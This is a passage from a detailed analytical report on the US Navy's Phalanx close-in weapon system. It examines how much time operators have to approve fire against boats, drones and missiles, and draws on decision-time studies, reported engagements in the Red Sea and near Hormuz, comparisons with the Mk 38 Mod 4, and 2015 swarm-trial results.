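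Advertising for the camera doesn't clarify this either. Leonardo DRS promises that customers can "Detect, Track and Engage Incoming Threats Automatically", but the slogan could refer only to missiles, which the camera also helps Phalanx engage.

The Navy training text *Close-In Weapon System Radar* explains who fires the gun in automatic and manual mode, but it introduces "Phalanx Surface Mode" separately and does not say who fires in that mode. The War Zone informally distinguishes fully manual, approval-to-fire and fully automatic settings, and describes the gun's use against small boats as manual.

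On this evidence, an operator approves fire in surface mode in normal use. It is less certain that the software enforces this, because no public source describes a lock that would prevent automatic fire at a boat. It is also unclear how much firing a single approval covers. The operator might have to hold down a control for as long as the gun fires, or might start a burst that the computer ends.

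In theory, Phalanx could also fire automatically on a boat outside surface mode. If the operator set automatic mode's minimum speed low enough, a very fast boat heading for the ship might pass the same tests as a missile, unless the computer rejects surface contacts in some other way. There is no public record of a crew doing this, but preventing automatic fire on boats depends on how the crew sets up automatic mode as well as on how surface mode works.

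### Watching for missiles at the same time

One mount cannot shoot at a boat and a missile at once unless they are in almost the same direction, because its one gun and one tracking radar must both point at the target.

While the gun points at a boat, the search radar could in principle keep scanning all round for missiles, because it has its own rotating antenna. If it found a subsonic missile on the opposite side of the ship, the missile would travel about 500 metres while the mount turned round. The tracking radar would then still have to lock on.

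No public source explains whether the software lets the gun switch to an incoming missile while an operator is using it against a boat. In surface mode, the computer might keep testing air contacts and switch to a missile by itself, warn the operator and wait, or stop looking for missiles until the operator changes mode. If it switches by itself, automatic fire remains possible during an engagement with a boat. If it does not, the ship gives up part of its last defence against missiles every time it uses the gun this way.

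General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems comes closest to addressing whether one mount can deal with a boat and a missile in the same minute. It says the infrared camera lets the gun engage boats "while simultaneously" extending the gun's reach against missiles. This most likely means that the camera helps against both threats, not that one mount can deal with both in the same minute.

Raytheon's plans for land bases suggest using more than one gun. Martin argues that defending an important site requires a system that can stop several types of threat "in a single engagement", and recommends at least two Phalanx mounts per site to provide all-round coverage and allow both guns to engage. A ship with two mounts could likewise use one against boats and leave the other in automatic mode against missiles, as long as they came from a direction the second gun could cover.

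A ship with one mount has to rely on its other weapons and sensors while the gun is in use. A radar such as the AN/SPQ-9B can still track missiles and boats at the same time, but this is harder in a narrow strait. Tiwari reports that ships there have to turn their air search radars down or off to avoid interfering with electronics on shore. The Phalanx search radar may therefore be most valuable for spotting missiles in the same waters where the crew is most likely to need the gun against boats.

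## How much time the operator has

An operator's decision time depends on how far away the target is when someone first considers it, how close it can come before the gun must fire, and how fast it is approaching:

*decision time = (range at first consideration − range at opening fire) ÷ closing speed*

According to NavWeaps, a Block 1 gun ranks threats at about 9,100 metres and has a maximum effective range of about 1,490 metres. The operator therefore has as long as a target takes to cover the 7,610 metres in between. The table shows that time for several targets, and the time left once they are within effective range.

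| Target | Closing speed | 9,100 m to 1,490 m | 1,490 m to the ship | 1,490 m to 500 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic missile | 850 m/s | 9 s | 2 s | 1 s |
| Subsonic missile | 300 m/s | 25 s | 5 s | 3 s |
| Drone | 50 m/s | 152 s | 30 s | 20 s |
| Boat and ship approaching each other | 41.2 m/s (80 knots) | 185 s | 36 s | 24 s |
| Boat approaching a stationary ship | 20.6 m/s (40 knots) | 369 s | 72 s | 48 s |

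The subsonic speed is close to the Mach 0.9 that *Close-In Weapon System Radar* gives for such missiles. It also matches the roughly 1,100 km/h that *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) reports for Houthi cruise missiles. The supersonic speed is about Mach 2.5, and the drone's 180 km/h is an assumption.

The calculation also assumes that:

- each target heads straight for the ship at a constant speed;
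- the Block 1 ranges still hold for Block 1B;
- somebody notices a boat or drone as far out as the computer ranks a missile;
- the crew waits to fire until the target is within maximum effective range.

Waiting to fire until the target is 1,490 metres away gives the operator as much time as possible. If the gun opened fire at the 3,600 metres NavWeaps gives for Block 1, the operator would have 18 seconds against a subsonic missile and 6 against a supersonic one. With the shorter ranges from the blog Naval Gazing, the operator has only 8 seconds against a subsonic missile. The rounds' flight time uses up at least another 1.3 seconds.

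The time is longer when measured from detection. A subsonic missile detected at 18.5 kilometres, the distance given in the NavWeaps essay, takes 57 seconds to come within effective range. This fits the Navy's figure of less than a minute from detection to engagement, but in manual mode the computer's tracking takes up part of that time.

### Why a boat's six minutes are misleading

At 9,100 metres, a ten-metre boat would be only about 20 pixels long in the thermal camera's narrow view. The operator could follow it but might not be able to tell it from any other boat, and could not see what its crew was doing.

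A group of fast boats in the Strait of Hormuz is not necessarily attacking, because smugglers run very fast boats between Iran and Oman. Kolve and Tompson (2012) make this point in *Countering a Swarm Attack*, which describes a simulator they built to train crews against groups of attacking boats. They want crews to recognise hostile acts such as opening a weapon launcher, but an attacker may do this only shortly before firing.

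If a boat shows its intent only at the gun's maximum effective range, the crew has 72 seconds before it arrives. From the same range, a drone would arrive in 30 seconds and a missile in 5. But a missile's speed and course usually reveal its intent much earlier, so 25 seconds for a missile is a more realistic estimate of the crew's time than six minutes for a boat.

The ship's own movement can shorten the time further. Kolve and Tompson note that ships often speed up in narrow straits to make an attack harder, which can raise the closing speed to 80 knots or more. At 80 knots, the operator has 36 seconds instead of 72.

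These times apply only to boats that must come close, such as suicide boats. Kolve and Tompson also describe boats with unguided rockets, which have to come well within 8 kilometres to fire, and boats with guided missiles that can fire from beyond sight. Both may be able to attack before Phalanx can reach them, which would leave its operator no useful time to decide.

### Several attackers at once

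The crew has to stop an attacker before it gets close enough to do damage. At the Naval Postgraduate School, Marshall, LeMay and colleagues simulated small-boat attacks on a US cruiser for *An Analysis of the Open Architecture Warfare System Domain Model* (2007). They set a keep-out line 500 metres from the ship for two-man personal watercraft carrying rocket-propelled grenades and explosives. A 40-knot boat takes 48 seconds to travel from the gun's maximum effective range to that line, and a drone takes 20 seconds.

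If each engagement takes 10 seconds, one mount could deal with four boats arriving together, or not quite two drones. The 10 seconds include turning the gun, deciding, firing and checking the result. If the boats were closing at 80 knots, the mount could deal with only two of them.

Ten seconds per boat is probably optimistic. Marshall and colleagues allowed 10 to 15 seconds for a close-in gun to react at the start, then 5 to 10 seconds for each firing cycle and another 5 to 10 to check for a kill. Even without the initial reaction, each boat would take 10 to 20 seconds, so the gun could engage two to four boats in the 48 seconds. Some boats would also need a second burst.

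In the first scenario, eight watercraft approached a cruiser from four directions, starting 3 kilometres away. The cruiser had two close-in guns and two larger ones. The command process, from confirming a radar track to assigning a weapon and getting the plan approved, took about 64 seconds on average, including 36 seconds for approval. At 40 knots, the watercraft needed about 121 seconds to reach the keep-out line, so the command process took more than half the available time. The cruiser stopped all eight in 48 per cent of 500 runs. In a second scenario, with fifty boats of various sizes, it stopped them all in only two of 500 runs, even with missiles and armed helicopters.

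The delays in the simulation are estimates. For example, the computer picked each approval time at random between 15 and 45 seconds. The study also once gives the watercraft's speed as 40 km/h instead of 40 knots, and the lower speed would nearly double the time available. The rules of engagement made the simulated crew's decision easier by treating any boat approaching at more than 35 knots as a threat. A real crew might have to work out whether such a boat belonged to a smuggler.

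### Ammunition

At the US Navy's lower rate of fire for boats and drones, a full magazine lasts 31 seconds. That is enough for ten boats if each takes three seconds of fire, but fewer than four if each takes eight. Against a single group of boats, the crew would therefore probably run out of time before it ran out of ammunition, unless the boats were hard to stop. Ammunition matters more if the boats come in waves.

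Marshall and colleagues gave each close-in gun 50 bursts per load. With a Phalanx magazine, that would be 31 rounds per burst, or about 0.6 seconds of fire. That looks like too few rounds if they are solid darts, since the burning fishing boat in Tiwari's account took many hits without sinking.

Reloading takes just under five minutes, according to NavWeaps, and needs at least two sailors besides the operator. A 40-knot boat covers about 6 kilometres in that time. If the gun ran out of ammunition when a second group of such boats was 5 kilometres away, they could reach the ship before the crew finished reloading. Firing at boats also leaves fewer rounds for missiles, so the operator has to consider how long to keep firing as well as whether to start.

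### How quickly people decide

There appear to be no public measurements of how long Phalanx operators take to decide, but researchers have studied similar decisions.

Hurault, Froger and colleagues (2025), in *Optimisation cognitive de la prise de décision dans les systèmes fortement automatisés*, timed 70 French fighter aircrew as they decided whether to shoot. Each participant read a five-second briefing and then watched a ten-second video of an aircraft diving towards a target. Firing was correct only if the target, a nearby landmark, their relative position and the aircraft's heading all matched the briefing. The 39 experts, who averaged about 1,180 flying hours, took 6.6 seconds and were right 72.8 per cent of the time. The 31 less experienced aircrew took 7.1 seconds and were right 54.6 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

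A 45-minute training session raised the second group's accuracy to 61.5 per cent and cut their average time to 6.4 seconds. Even experts who knew what to look for got more than a quarter of the decisions wrong. The videos lasted only ten seconds, and average times might have been higher without that limit.

A second experiment resembled a ship's combat information centre more closely but used novices. In *Measuring Decision Accuracy and Confidence of Mock Air Defence Operators*, Adams-White, Wheatcroft and Jump (2018) showed 60 people at the University of Liverpool a simulated radar screen. Participants had 20 seconds to choose one of three responses to each of 30 events, and four naval warfare experts had agreed on the best response in advance. For the ten most critical events, such as an aircraft showing hostile intent, participants chose the best response about five times on average, compared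 with about three expected from guessing. The experiment does not show how quickly participants decided or how trained operators would have performed.

People take longer when they first have to work out what is happening. In *Police Perfection*, 96 police officers took an average of 22 seconds to understand a scenario and another 14 to decide what to do, 36 seconds in all. The times varied widely, and one officer took 101 seconds just to understand a scenario. Police work differs from naval defence, but the study may be a better guide to how long it takes to judge an unfamiliar boat than a test with a fixed checklist.

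More time does not guarantee a correct decision. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a hostile aircraft and shot it down with missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the official report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the captain decided to engage about 3 minutes 40 seconds after he first learned that the aircraft might be a threat. That is longer than an operator has against a drone in the calculation above. But the captain was also dealing with a jammed gun, a sharp emergency turn and an Iranian patrol plane approaching from another direction.

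### How many targets an operator can approve

These studies suggest that a trained person needs roughly 7 seconds to check a target against known criteria, and that someone facing an unclear situation may need roughly 36 seconds.

A supersonic missile leaves the operator too little time for meaningful approval, because the computer's tracking and the flight of the rounds take up part of the nine seconds. With a subsonic missile, an operator in manual mode can press the button in time and may even have time for a seven-second check. But most of the information the operator would use for that check comes from the computer that recommended firing.

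In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) used information theory to estimate how much the outcome of such a joint decision depends on the person. They found that the person's share is often low, even when the person has a major role. Their model leaves out time, but a shortage of time would presumably reduce the share further.

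The operator has enough time for approval when facing a single boat. Even if the boat's intent becomes clear only at 1,490 metres, the operator has 48 seconds, which is longer than either benchmark. With a single drone, the operator has 20 seconds from the same point. That is enough to check the drone against known criteria but not to work out an unclear situation, so the operator has to start judging the drone further out.

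When several attackers arrive together, the number one operator can approve separately depends on how far away they are when the crew recognises them. If the crew recognises them only at 1,490 metres, and each ten-second engagement includes a seven-second decision, one operator can no longer approve each target separately once there are five boats or two drones. If the boats are closing at 80 knots, three are enough to exceed the limit.

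Earlier recognition would give a crew time to judge about ten boats or four drones, one after another at 36 seconds each, while the targets covered the 7,610 metres. The gun would then be the bottleneck, since it would still have to hit them all in the last kilometre and a half.

This arithmetic also assumes that the fifth decision takes no longer than the first. Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026), in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, warn that several drones at once can leave operators reacting to alarms instead of anticipating events. They estimate that operators may have only "a few tens of seconds" to detect, classify, escalate and respond, which is similar to the time calculated for a drone recognised late. Adams-White and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when participants had more aircraft to watch, but participants did not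 report a higher workload either, so the study may not have tested overload.

If there are more attacking boats than the crew can judge, the extra boats get through as long as the gun waits for the operator, because surface mode does not turn into operator supervision by itself. The crew could instead approve a whole group at once. An officer could declare every boat in a formation hostile, and the operator would then fire at one after another. Nobody would decide separately about each boat, and the operator's main remaining power would be to hold fire or stop. This is close to supervision, and the change would be complete if the mount chose its targets and fired at them automatically.

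Marshall and colleagues roughly estimated the benefit of faster decisions. When they set all the command delays to zero, the cruiser stopped all eight watercraft in 64 per cent of runs instead of 48. Cutting the slowest human steps by 30 per cent raised the rate to 62 per cent. Against fifty boats, removing the delays raised the success rate only from 0.4 to 8.2 per cent. The remaining failures must have come from late detection, missed shots and weapons that were busy with other boats, which automatic approval would not fix.

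## Drones and slow aircraft

Many drones fly about as slowly as light aircraft, and the gun's radars cannot establish which of the two a target is. The Iranian Shahed and similar propeller-driven attack drones cruise at roughly 50 metres per second, a small civil aeroplane at about 60 and a naval helicopter at about 70. Shooting down the wrong drone, like shooting down the wrong missile, kills nobody aboard, but firing on a crewed aircraft mistaken for a drone could kill the people in it.

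The thermal camera can help, but an object's apparent size may mislead the operator. In the narrow view at five kilometres, an attack drone with a 2.5-metre wingspan would be about 9 pixels wide and a light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan about 40. A drone at 1.5 kilometres would look about as large as a light aircraft at 6.6 kilometres, so the operator also needs the range from the radar. Even with the range, size does not distinguish light aircraft from the larger military drones, which can have wingspans of 15 metres or more. A one-metre-wide cockpit at five kilometres covers about four pixels, too few to show whether anyone is in it.

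### Which drones could meet the tests for automatic fire

Before firing automatically, the computer checks whether a target is approaching, whether it can reach the ship, and whether its speed is within limits set by the crew. No public source gives those limits. The table applies the three tests to several kinds of aircraft, using each type's typical speed.

| Aircraft | Speed | Closing and able to reach the ship? | Within the speed limits? |
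|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-powered attack drone flying at the ship | 150 m/s or more | Yes | Probably |
| Propeller-driven attack drone flying at the ship | about 50 m/s | Yes | Only if the crew sets a low minimum |
| Propeller-driven drone circling near the ship | about 50 m/s | On and off, as the range falls and rises | Only if the crew sets a low minimum |
| Small battery-powered drone | about 15 m/s | Yes, if it approaches | Almost certainly not |
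| Light aircraft or helicopter flying towards the ship | 60 to 70 m/s | Yes | Only if the crew sets a low minimum |

A minimum speed of 100 metres per second would exclude nearly all helicopters and light aircraft but include a subsonic missile flying at 300. It would also exclude the propeller-driven drones that navies now meet most often. The crew could lower the minimum to 40 to include those drones, but the computer would then accept light aircraft and helicopters too, because they fly faster than the drones. Setting the maximum at 55 would exclude most of those aircraft, but also every missile. No single pair of limits can include both missiles and slow drones while excluding the crewed aircraft whose speeds lie between them.

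The main difficulty with drones is identifying them, and radar detection is less of a problem than it is with boats. A drone approaching at 50 metres per second produces a Doppler shift about a sixth as large as a subsonic missile's, but more than three times as large as a 30-knot boat's. The processor should therefore separate a drone from the waves more easily than a boat, although a small drone also returns a weaker echo.

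A drone's heading does not reliably show its target either. In December 2023 the destroyer USS Mason was on its way to help an oil tanker under attack in the Red Sea when it shot down a drone "headed in the direction of the ship". Correll (2023) reports in *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time* that a defence official did not specify whether the drone was aimed at Mason. A drone flying toward a merchant ship on the far side of a destroyer can pass the same tests as one attacking the destroyer.

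Drones can also loiter for longer than missiles can. Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026), based on an interview with an anonymous Navy official, describes an engagement off Israel on 15 June 2025. Several unidentified drones circled the destroyer USS Thomas Hudner at 7,500 feet (about 2,290 metres). That is well beyond Phalanx's effective range, so the gun could probably not have hit them even directly overhead.

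One drone then dropped several thousand feet and accelerated towards the ship. The crew manoeuvred evasively to find out whether it was attacking, judged it hostile and hit it less than a mile away with an Evolved Sea Sparrow missile. A second drone, following close behind, was already too near for the ship's missiles. The five-inch gun hit it with the third shot, when the drone was a few hundred feet from the ship.

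Manoeuvring gave the crew information that the three tests would not. If a ship turns and a drone turns with it, the drone is probably following the ship. But the manoeuvres also took time, and the second drone was perhaps two seconds from impact when the shell hit it. Naval News writes that the ship's "combat management system decided" to use the five-inch gun. This could mean that software chose the weapon, or be loose wording for the crew's decision. The article does not say whether a person approved the shot.

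The article does not mention Phalanx, though the drone had come well within its range. Phalanx may have been unable to point toward the drone, or may have been set to ignore slow targets. The five-inch gun may also have been ready sooner.

### Which mode crews use against drones

The US Navy does not say publicly which mode crews use against drones. Its fact sheet groups drones with boats and helicopters, separately from the missiles and fast aircraft that the gun engages automatically. Contract notices reproduced by Defense Industry Daily make a similar division and describe the camera as providing a capability against "asymmetric warfare threats". These groupings suggest that an operator controls the gun against drones, but the notices describe equipment, not rules for crews.

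Martin's briefing for Raytheon defines surface mode as covering small, fast boats and "Slow Flying Helicopters and Aircraft". It lists drones among the threats that a defended site should be able to defeat, but does not say which mode would be used against them. Its list of test targets includes a twin-propeller transport aircraft and three types of helicopter, but combines anti-air and surface mode tests, so it does not show which mode was used against each target.

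Most likely, an operator engages slow drones in surface mode. A fast, jet-powered drone would then count as a high-speed aircraft, and the anti-air mode the captain had chosen would determine whether the gun fired at it automatically.

Crews may also be able to lower the minimum speed and keep the gun in manual mode. The computer would then find slow drones and recommend fire, and the operator would decide whether to shoot at each one. The search radar would cover the whole horizon, which the camera cannot do. However, the computer would also recommend firing at any helicopter or light aircraft flying towards the ship, and the operator would have to reject those recommendations. No public source reports a crew using the gun this way.

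An attack that mixes drones with missiles makes the choice harder. In automatic mode, a high minimum speed would leave the slow drones to other weapons, while a low one would put helicopters and light aircraft at risk, including the ship's own returning helicopter. The captain could reduce the risk by keeping friendly aircraft away, but has no such control over civil traffic.

### Drones in the Red Sea

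As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public report of Phalanx shooting down a drone at sea. This is mainly because other weapons reach drones first, and partly because the US Navy rarely names the weapon it used.

Phalanx was first used in the Red Sea campaign in January 2024, when USS Gravely shot down a cruise missile with it, according to TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. Other weapons must therefore have destroyed every drone that the ships had shot down by then. On 19 October 2023, for example, the destroyer USS Carney used missiles and its main gun to shoot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles in ten hours.

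The best public figures for the campaign come from Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the commander of the Navy's surface forces, who gave a tally in January 2025. According to TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*, ships had fired:

- 120 SM-2 missiles, the Navy's standard long-range defence against aircraft and anti-ship missiles;
- 80 SM-6 missiles, which can also stop some ballistic missiles;
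- 20 Evolved Sea Sparrow and SM-3 missiles combined;
- 160 shells from five-inch guns.

That makes 220 missiles and 160 shells, or 380 rounds. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025), on Military.com, reports that the same ammunition was fired in "380 separate engagements". This looks like a misreading of the total, because ships often fire more than once at a target. McLane put the average at about two rounds for each incoming missile, and Thomas Hudner used three shells on the drone it hit at close range.

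The tally has no figure for Phalanx, but Gravely fired the gun during the period McLane was describing. The tally therefore omits at least one engagement and may omit others, including some against drones.

American ships, aircraft and submarines had engaged more than 400 drones and missiles by then, according to TWZ. At two rounds per target, the ships' 380 rounds would account for about 190 of them. The ships' share would be higher if they averaged fewer rounds per target, as Carney did when it fired 71 missiles in 55 engagements, according to Fabey (2025) in *Surface Navy 2025*. Even so, aircraft and other means probably dealt with a large part of the total, perhaps half.

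Aircraft took on more of the drones as the campaign went on. Captain Marvin Scott, who commanded the air group on the carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower, told Janes that ships had at first shot down drones mostly with SM-2s and SM-6s, before the carrier's aircraft relieved some of the pressure on the ships. McLane later said that crews were using five-inch guns, electronic countermeasures and aircraft against "more modest threats" such as attack drones.

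Cost was one reason for the change. Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles* gives prices of up to $2.5 million for an SM-2 and about $4.3 million for an SM-6. A Hellfire, one of the smaller missiles that the Navy turned to by mid-2024, costs about $150,000. The other reason was that small drones often came inside the missiles' minimum range, Bryan Clark, a retired Navy commander at the Hudson Institute, told the site.

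Phalanx ought to be most useful against a drone that close. But the five-inch gun also covers that range and reaches much further out, so a crew that uses it early enough can destroy the drone before Phalanx is needed. Many of the drones were also attacking merchant ships, and Phalanx cannot protect a tanker several miles away. Warships rely mainly on missiles to defend a wide area, as the researcher Sidharth Kaushal explains in RUSI's *How US warships are shooting down Houthi drones in the Red Sea* (2023).

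The Navy also responded to the drone attacks by updating the software of Aegis, the combat system that connects a destroyer's radars and weapons. After studying the engagements, it sent the updates to ships already in the region. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks said some of them helped to counter drones but would not describe the changes (Eckstein, 2024, *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*), so it is unclear whether they affected how ships distinguish drones from crewed aircraft.

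### Drones in the 2026 fighting with Iran

The fighting with Iran has produced one report of Phalanx firing while drones were attacking. On 7 May 2026, during a ceasefire, the destroyers USS Truxtun, USS Mason and USS Rafael Peralta passed through the Strait of Hormuz under attack from Iranian missiles, drones and small boats. Unnamed officials told CBS News (*U.S. strikes 2 Iranian ports as American warships come under fire*) that the ships fired their five-inch guns and close-in weapon systems over several hours. Gun crews on deck and Apache helicopters joined in.

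The officials did not say what Phalanx fired at or whether it hit anything. The ships reportedly opened fire to keep away boats that had come close, but that fire could have come from Phalanx, the deck guns or both. Phalanx could equally have been firing at drones or missiles. CENTCOM (2026) confirmed the attack and said that no US ship was hit, but did not name the weapons its forces used.

This is still the strongest evidence that a Phalanx crew may have used the gun against boats or drones in combat. All three kinds of target were present, so the choice of mode mattered. The report does not record which mode the crews chose.

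Other accounts from 2026 either credit a different weapon or name none:

- In February a fighter jet shot down an Iranian drone approaching the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, as Toropin and Amiri (2026), in *US shoots down Iranian drone approaching aircraft carrier*, reported.
- In early June, US forces shot down six attack drones in two days around the Strait of Hormuz, according to the AFP report in Space War's *US says it destroyed two Iran drones targeting Hormuz shipping*, which does not name the weapons.
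- Bahtic does not report which weapons destroyed the twelve drones credited to USS Spruance, which came home in November after a year at sea.

Spruance had also shot down seven attack drones on its previous deployment, to the Red Sea in 2024, and McLane did not break down that figure by weapon either. Phalanx could in theory have shot down any of the 19 drones, but given what ships in the Red Sea were using, missiles and the five-inch gun are much more likely for most of them.

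Footage of Phalanx firing during the war does not necessarily show an engagement. CENTCOM's *USS Bainbridge Conducts a CWIS Pre-Action Calibration* (2026), a video from 19 March, shows the crew firing the gun to check its aim.

### The Mk 38 Mod 4

The US Navy has another gun for the same targets, the Mk 38 Mod 4, a remotely operated mount with a 30 mm cannon and a heavy machine gun on top. The destroyer USS Mustin received the first one in 2024, and its crew fired the guns in training in August 2026. The Mustin still appeared to be the only ship with the system in September, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Destroyer Packs New ‘Piggy-Backed’ Point Defense System*.

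Earlier versions of the Mk 38 gun defended ships mainly against boats. Naval News' *US Navy completes first MK 38 MOD 4 GWS install* reports that the Navy bought the Mod 4 to correct weaknesses in its defences against drones and unmanned boats. This probably refers to weaknesses in the older Mk 38s, not in Phalanx. But if the Navy had been satisfied with Phalanx as a counter-drone gun, it would have had less reason to fix the problem on another mount.

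| | Phalanx Block 1B | Mk 38 Mod 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main gun | Six-barrelled 20 mm | Single-barrelled 30 mm, plus a machine gun |
| Rounds a minute against drones | 3,000 | 100 or 200 |
| How a round does damage | Must hit the target | Can hit the target or burst near it |
| Radar | Its own search and tracking radars | The ship's, through Aegis |
| Camera | Thermal, on the gun mount | Television and thermal, elsewhere on the ship |
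| Measuring range | Tracking radar | Laser rangefinder, and probably the ship's radar |
| Automatic fire | Yes, against missiles and fast aircraft | No public source describes any |

In five seconds, Phalanx fires 250 rounds at its lower rate and the 30 mm gun fires at most 17. The larger gun makes up for some of this difference with air-burst shells, which explode near a target and spread fragments. These shells are well suited to small drones, which are hard to hit directly but easy to damage. An engineer on the programme says in *NSWCDD delivers next-generation MK 38 defense system* (Kunstmann, 2026) that the larger calibre also gives the gun more range.

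The most useful difference for the operator is the separate camera, which can inspect a drone, boat or airliner while the gun points elsewhere. Kunstmann says the preceding version, which also separated the camera from the gun, reduced the chance of alerting an adversary.

One camera may limit the system to one target at a time. Trevithick notes that it is unclear how a ship would aim several of these mounts at once, because the guns do not appear to have their own sights. Radar data from Aegis could solve this for some targets, probably including drones. But the operator would then be approving fire at a drone that the camera was not pointed at.

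There is little public evidence that the gun works against drones. In a July 2022 test on the Potomac River, it engaged fixed and moving targets on the water and in the air with live ammunition. Kunstmann calls the test successful but does not give the number of targets, hits or rounds fired. There is no public report of the gun's use in combat.

The Navy ordered 15 of the mounts in 2023 and still intends to put the system on all its newer destroyers. Trevithick reports that it is also working to replace Phalanx with Rolling Airframe Missile launchers on every version of that destroyer class, partly to improve defence against drones. If both plans go ahead, a destroyer will use guided missiles and a slower-firing, operator-controlled gun for close defence against drones. Phalanx would remain on other American ships and in allied navies.

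### Phalanx on land

The US Army's land-based Phalanx, also called Centurion, is a Block 1B gun on a trailer with its own power and cooling. According to Martin, its gun mount shares 99.9 per cent of its hardware with the Navy's version. The United States and Britain have deployed it, and American forces used it in Iraq.

Even at the lower rate of fire, a three-second burst fires 150 rounds, most of which will miss a target as small as a mortar bomb. Raytheon warns in its briefing that the Navy's standard solid dart "could be lethal" when it lands, so the Army uses self-destructing rounds.

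Martin writes in one place that this self-destructing ammunition "eliminates" collateral damage and in another that it "reduces" it. The weaker claim is more believable, since fragments still fall and some rounds may fail to explode. Self-destruction also does not protect an aircraft that the gun hits by mistake.

Bases often have their own runways, so friendly and civil aircraft may share the sky with incoming shells. Raytheon says the gun should have "no-engage sectors", directions in which it will not fire, and that operators should be able to change them while it is running. For example, they could stop the gun from firing into the approach to a runway while an aircraft is landing. Raytheon also says a site can add a radar that identifies friendly aircraft, and that operators can use the camera to look at a target.

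The Army also connects the gun to the network that its short-range air-defence battalions use. According to Defense Industry Daily, the network sounds alarms to warn people on the base once a radar detects a shell. A fire-control system then predicts the shell's path, ranks the threats and sends the gun a direction to search. The shared network should also help operators keep track of friendly aircraft, which a ship's Phalanx cannot do on its own.

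Neither source specifies who gives final permission to fire. The equipment appears to allow both operator-approved and automatic fire, so the mode soldiers use would depend on the Army's rules, which may differ from base to base.

Shells and rockets are easier to tell from aircraft than drones are. A mortar bomb after it leaves the tube, and an unguided rocket after its motor burns out, follow a curved path that depends on gravity and air resistance. The gun's computer uses this path to predict where the weapon will land. An aeroplane in normal flight does not follow such a path, so a gun that fires only at falling objects headed for the base is unlikely to hit one.

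That safeguard does not work against drones, because a drone flies level, turns and holds its height like a light aircraft, so the computer cannot pick it out by a curved fall. To fire at drones, the crew would have to rely on closed sectors, identification signals, the camera and knowledge of which aircraft were expected. A ship's crew faces a similar difficulty, but a base has more ways to control the traffic around it.

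The land version's record against drones is hard to establish. Raytheon said in 2007 that the gun was "proven in battle", but its stated mission then was to stop rockets and mortar bombs. Neither the company's briefing nor Defense Industry Daily gives a count of drones shot down. The Army is more likely than either to hold the figures, so their absence from these sources does not show that the guns have failed against drones or never engaged them.

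Taiwan's experience suggests that even a foreign buyer may have trouble getting test results. In 2018 its military sought a gun that could automatically defend air bases against threats ranging from subsonic missiles to drones. It considered buying three sets of the land-based Phalanx but dropped the plan in 2020, after the Pentagon said it had no evaluation data for the weapon, according to Defense Industry Daily. Raytheon had described the system as "proven in testing" thirteen years earlier, so the missing data may have been a particular kind of official evaluation. Taiwan also wanted to defend a whole airfield, but the gun can protect only a small area around itself.

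## How well operators identify and stop small boats

There is no published figure for how often Phalanx crews stop small boats. Raytheon has listed the targets it used in tests but not the results, and the Pentagon's published findings concern other weapons. The closest evidence comes from a 2015 trial of another ship's guns and the fighting around the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. There is more evidence on whether crews can tell attackers from harmless boats and aircraft, though much of it comes from their mistakes.

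### Tests of Phalanx against boats

Martin's 2007 briefing lists the targets against which Raytheon considered Phalanx proven. Those most relevant to surface mode are:

- a jet ski;
- boats 18 and 35 feet long (5.5 and 10.7 metres);
- boats travelling at 50 and 80 knots;
- three types of helicopter;
- a swimmer.

The list omits the number of runs, hits and rounds fired, and the distance at which each boat stopped. It also leaves out whether the boats came alone or in groups, and whether they turned to avoid fire.

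The gun may not have fired at everything on the list. One picture is captioned "Track Only Op", so at least one test involved following a target without shooting at it. The swimmer was presumably also only tracked, unless Raytheon used a dummy. Tracking a swimmer would show that the equipment can follow a very small target in the water, which could matter against divers carrying explosives, but not that the gun can hit such a target.

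The missing conditions matter because a weapon can work well in one situation and fail in another. The *FY 2015 Annual Report* (2016) of the Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), describes a case in which someone averaged a 100 per cent rating in one set of conditions with a zero in another and called the system 50 per cent effective. DOT&E also found that a helicopter sight for aiming missiles at small, fast boats fell well below its required performance in one scenario because of a combination of two factors. A simple average would probably have hidden that combination.

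DOT&E does not appear to have published any finding on Phalanx against boats. In an entry on close-in weapon systems, it assessed the missile-firing SeaRAM mount, but only against anti-ship missiles, and had too little test data to measure its performance meaningfully. In July 2022 the Navy tested how well the combat system of the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford tracked surface targets and drones. According to DOT&E, surface target failures forced the testers to depart from their plan.

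### The 2015 swarm trials

The closest published test of guns against a group of boats involved USS Coronado, a littoral combat ship. The Navy built these small, fast warships for coastal waters, and fighting small boats was one of their main jobs. Coronado carried a 57 mm gun and a set of 30 mm guns. Army Recognition describes one of these guns as firing 200 rounds a minute and aiming with an infrared sensor, a low-light television camera and a laser rangefinder. Its operator therefore had a picture much like the one on a Phalanx console, plus a laser to measure range.

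In the first trials, off California from 18 to 22 July 2015, USS Coronado "successfully tracked and neutralized" single boats and groups of boats, according to *USS Coronado (LCS 4) Conducts Live Fire Testing* (2015) by NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys and maintains ships.

Three mock engagements with small swarms followed in August and September. DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS) and Associated Mission Modules* records that the ship eventually defeated every boat, but that an attacker got inside the "keep-out" range in two of the three. Destroying a boat inside that range can be too late, because one full of explosives or armed with short-range rockets may already have done its damage.

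The crew used a lot of ammunition in all three engagements. Capaccio (2016), in *U.S. Navy's LCS Struggles to Fend Off Swarm Attacks, Tests Show*, reports that network faults repeatedly disrupted the flow of information to the guns. Problems raising and lowering the guns interrupted firing more than a dozen times. Michael Gilmore, then head of DOT&E, called the attack a "relative modest threat" and doubted that the ship could cope with harder attacks.

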